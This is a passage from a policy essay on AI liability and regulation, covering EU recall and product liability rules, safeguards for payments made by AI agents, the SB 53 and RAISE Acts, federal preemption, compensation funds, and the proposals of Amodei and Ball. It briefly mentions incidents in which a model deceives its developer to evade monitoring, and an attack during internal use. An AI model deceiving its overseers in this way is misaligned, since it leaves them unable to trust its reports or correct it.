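The Act defines the recall of an AI system as getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling it. For published weights, that would in practice mean ending official downloads. Article 93 also applies only to providers. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes a provider only by using more than a third as much computing as the original training took. The article therefore does not cover a hobbyist who removes a model's safeguards in an afternoon. National authorities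 can still act against products that companies build on the model.

The European Commission has a better chance of preventing harm before a model is published. It points out that companies must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and that most of these companies have signed a code of practice on assessing the risks. So officials will often know about a model months before anyone can download it. It is less clear whether they could forbid a first release, since Article 93 calls for evidence of a serious risk and the developer may not have produced any.

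### Keeping an agent's transactions reversible

Payment systems have mostly become faster, which makes an agent's mistakes harder to reverse. Eurozone banks must now be able to send a payment within ten seconds at any hour. The x402 protocol, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase launched in 2025, lets an agent pay a website in digital dollars with no account and no way to dispute the charge.

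Briefly holding payments can save more than it costs. Suppose a company's AI purchasing agent pays out $2 million a day. Holding every payment for a day costs the suppliers about $100,000 a year if they could have earned 5% interest on the money. If there is a 10% chance each year that the agent sends a day's payments to people nobody can find, the expected loss is $200,000 a year. The delay is therefore worthwhile if somebody reviews the payments during that day and catches more than half of such errors.

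Britain has a narrow version of this rule. Since October 2024, its banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they reasonably suspect fraud. This would not cover an agent's mistaken order from an honest shop. EU consumers have a broader right to withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days, and since 19 June 2026 online sellers have had to provide a clearly labelled button for this. That right should protect a person whose assistant mistakenly orders 100 chairs, but not a business whose agent makes the same mistake.

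Spending limits help only if they apply to the right quantity. In the camera shop example, the agent sold 50 lenses for a total of $100. A rule that sent every order above $5,000 to a human would not have caught this sale, but a minimum price of, say, half the list price would have.

Limits also need to be visible to the other side, because a private limit probably won't release a company from its agent's order. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, the user signs a digital record of what the agent may buy and for how much. In March 2026 Mastercard introduced a similar system, Verifiable Intent, developed with Google. A shop that accepts an order above a limit it could have read would struggle to argue that the agent appeared to have authority. The record also protects the shop, because a customer can't easily disown an order that fits what he signed.

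Confirmation steps are the most familiar safeguard and probably the easiest to defeat. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved 93% of its permission requests, which suggests that many people stop reading them. Requests should get more attention if they are rare and limited to actions that are hard to undo.

Identifying agents has a different drawback, since shops can then turn them away. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent posed as an ordinary browser. In March 2026, a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of customers' Amazon accounts, but an appeals court soon suspended the order. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, so a rule requiring agents to identify themselves could help it shut out competitors unless the rule also limited shops' grounds for refusing agents.

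### Keeping harm provable

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first American law to require safety disclosures from developers of the most advanced models. They must publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and the law protects employees who report dangers, as Anthropic explains. A company that breaks its own published commitments faces penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The governor vetoed a broader bill in 2024, and Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, said the new one moved away from liability and towards transparency, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*.

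Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. But the definition of such an incident covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, so lawyers could argue over whether it includes an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which hurt nobody. The reports are exempt from public records requests, so they are more useful to officials than to a victim looking for evidence.

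New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to report an incident within 72 hours, creates an office to oversee them, and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An earlier version would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor and legislature dropped that clause. Neither state's law gives victims a new right to sue.

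Even so, what companies publish under these laws could help victims who sue for negligence. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary safety standards already carry legal weight, because American courts consider both what would have been reasonable and what an industry usually does. They cite a 1932 ruling that tugboats should have carried working radios, even though most did not, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo. A developer that skips a cheap test its competitors have publicly committed to would be in a similar position to the tugboats' owner.

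Logs matter most for ordinary injuries. The EU's AI Act will require users of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but this duty has been postponed to December 2027. Six months is also short, given that some postmasters had to explain shortfalls from 20 years earlier.

Users lose some privacy when companies store chat logs for longer. For more than four months in 2025, a judge in *The New York Times*'s copyright case made OpenAI keep even chats that users had deleted, and the court later ordered it to hand over 20 million anonymised conversations. A law could reduce this loss by requiring companies to encrypt old logs and open them only for a court or the user concerned.

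Training records are improving too. Since 2026 California has required developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data, and the EU requires something similar. Under the EU's template, developers also list any other models that generated some of the data, which would help a court trace a distilled copy. Neither summary is detailed enough for someone to tell whether a particular photo is in the data.

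### Will federal law replace the state laws?

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered officials to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal those laws.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also stop states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate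 draft in September went further on both safety rules and preemption. It would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

Congress had passed none of this by early December. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but Trump can veto what they pass. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), Juan Londono of the libertarian Cato Institute sees a chance for light rules that could survive a veto. A month earlier, he argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal law is worth having only if it replaces the state laws, because a patchwork is costly and confusing. By contrast, David Rubenstein argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* (2026) that states have an opportunity,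 and perhaps a moral duty, to protect people unless Congress acts.

The wording of any federal law restricting state AI rules will matter for lawsuits as well as for SB 53 and RAISE, because negligence and product liability are mostly state law. A ban on state laws that target AI development would probably leave general negligence law alone, since that law isn't specific to AI. A broader ban on state "requirements" for AI might also block negligence suits, because American courts have sometimes treated a jury's verdict as a requirement. Medical device makers escaped many suits this way.

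### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU has done more than the United States to make lawsuits over software winnable. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly covers software, including AI. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. The directive also drops the rules that excluded property claims below €500 and let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability.

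| Harm | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Death or physical injury | Yes |
| Psychological harm that a doctor recognises | Yes |
| Private files that the software destroys | Yes |
| Distress without any medical condition | No |
| A leak of private information, or discrimination, with no other damage | No, though other laws may help |
| A company's losses when its agent sells too cheaply | No |

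The rules on evidence address the problem that defeated many postmasters. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proving it excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A bereaved family would still have to show that a chatbot probably contributed to a suicide, but would not have to explain how its weights produced a particular answer.

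A company can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may remove this defence in some cases. The defence is hard to win because the company's own failure to look is no excuse. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in April 2025, but one was clearly possible.

Companies are also responsible for defects that arise after a sale if they still control the product, for example through updates. This rule fits hosted models well, but the developer of a published model may argue that it lost control at release and that someone else's fine-tuning caused the defect.

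The directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A student who posts a model for free is exempt, but a company that builds the model into a product it sells is liable for the model's defects. It is less clear whether a large company is acting commercially when it releases free weights to attract customers to its paid services. Until courts decide, people harmed by a downloaded model can't be sure that its maker owes them compensation.

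In September 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts presume a link between a company's carelessness and what its AI did, and order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Several governments and industry groups had doubted that the directive was needed alongside the AI Act and the new product rules, and the Commission was under pressure to cut regulation. Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on the proposal, objected strongly. The withdrawal most affects people with the losses in the last two rows of the table, who now depend on 27 countries' different rules on proof.

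### Keeping money available

No government requires developers of general-purpose models to insure against the harm they might do. The European Parliament asked in 2020 for compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI, but the Commission left it out of its proposals. Such rules exist mainly for self-driving cars. California requires companies to show that they can pay $5 million in damages before they test such cars on its roads. In Britain the insurer must compensate people whom a self-driving car injures, and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, so victims don't have to wait while two companies argue over whose software failed.

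Developers have less reason to be careful when bankruptcy would limit what they pay for harm. Requiring them to carry insurance or post a bond would restore some of that caution, as it did among Texas oil companies, but only if insurers can tell careful developers from careless ones. The requirement would also exclude some developers who release good models for free and have no income to pay a premium. Requiring a bond only for models above a certain level of dangerous capability would spare most of them.

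A compensation fund is easier to set up. The United States taxes childhood vaccines 75 cents per dose for each disease they prevent, and uses the money to compensate people they injure, regardless of fault. If a chatbot with 500 million users produced 10,000 serious claims worth $100,000 each, a fund would need $1 billion, or $2 per user. But a flat levy charges careful and careless companies the same, so it compensates victims without making anyone safer. A fund works best as an addition to liability, paying victims first and then suing the company responsible.

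### Amodei's outline and the charge of regulatory capture

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the most detailed proposal from an AI company, having called for slower development in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of the whole industry.

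Under the rules described in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), companies would assess each frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents. The government could block a model's release, or even its internal training, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. It would have to follow a defined procedure meant to prevent secret or arbitrary decisions. Covering internal use would matter in cases like the Hugging Face attack.

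Amodei also suggests that a company should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to build the next one. The company could still publish the model's weights on the first day, so the power to block releases would do far more to keep legal remedies workable. The inside evaluators, like bank examiners, would have roughly the same access as an employee. They could find evidence that a developer had no reason to look for, which neither lawsuits nor SB 53 achieves.

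According to Michael Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026), Amodei thinks that complying with the rules should not protect companies from liability, and that a federal law should mostly leave states free to go further. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic had already said it would support preempting state laws only if the federal law was strong enough.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. He argued that the requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that businesses making many small custom models cannot (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). VandeHei and Allen reply that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, because people can download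 and alter them.

Both points are fair, but they favor different rules. SB 53 exempts smaller companies from its main duties, which largely meets Sacks's objection about cost but leaves out a small company with a dangerous model. In October Sacks attacked a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written, because it would cover any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). SB 53's threshold is ten times higher. Computing gets cheaper every year, so a fixed threshold that covers only a few very large companies today will probably cover start-ups before long. Rules based on what a model can do in tests would stay useful for longer, but someone would have to pay for the tests.

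Other critics distrust Amodei for nearly the opposite reason. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He objects to letting the industry police itself. Amodei largely agrees, since a single company that refuses to cooperate can endanger everyone. The test of the charge of regulatory capture will be whether a final law makes Anthropic do anything it would not have done voluntarily.

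### Protection from lawsuits in return for oversight

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), policy researcher Dean Ball proposes that governments license private bodies to certify developers that choose to join. If a developer met its body's heightened standard of care, nobody could sue it in tort over customers' misuse of its models. Civil rights and consumer protection claims could still proceed. Several bodies would compete, and Ball includes safeguards to stop them from competing by being lenient.

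Ball thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly. He also prefers supervising companies to supervising models, because developers now update models almost weekly and any definition of a frontier model soon goes out of date. Like Sacks, he worries that fixed thresholds would eventually cover small firms.

Victims would gain from Ball's scheme only if its oversight prevents enough harm to make up for the claims they lose. Suppose a criminal uses a chatbot to attack a hospital and causes $50 million of damage. The criminal has no money, and the hospital has a 10% chance of winning full damages from the developer. The hospital's expected loss per attack is $45 million under existing law and $50 million under the scheme, so hospitals are better off under the scheme if oversight prevents more than a tenth of the attacks, which is a modest requirement. But if a body certifies a careless developer,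 the hospital loses its claim and gets no added protection in return.

Protecting developers from liability works worst when they publish their models' weights. Ball acknowledges that these developers often can't monitor use or guarantee that safeguards stay in place, and says it is unclear how to solve this. If they could still get protection, a victim might have nobody with money left to sue. Kierans and colleagues point to the opposite rule in the nuclear industry, where an operator stays liable for harm that third parties cause if its own security was inadequate. A compromise would be to protect only developers that also pay into a compensation fund, much as American nuclear operators must carry insurance in return for a limit on their liability.

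### Leaving AI to existing law

The law professor Zephyr Teachout thinks special AI rules mostly serve the companies. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she argues that AI companies have announced they are on track to build "illegally dangerous products", and then asked for a regulator of their own, preemption of state law, and immunity from laws against collusion. She thinks each request would free AI from laws that already apply to it.

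Recent experience gives her argument some support. State attorneys general have sued OpenAI under general consumer protection and public nuisance laws, while Congress has passed nothing. Legislatures can also fix gaps that AI exposes in general law at little cost. Since January 2026, a California statute has barred defendants who developed, altered or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The statute requires no inspectors and costs careful companies nothing.

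But Teachout objects to immunity and preemption, and most of the rules in this section include neither. Requiring a company to keep logs or carry insurance does not free it from liability, just as compulsory car insurance does not free drivers from theirs. Her argument is strong against Ball's scheme and any federal law that overrides state courts, but much weaker against a pause for testing before a company publishes weights that no court could recall.
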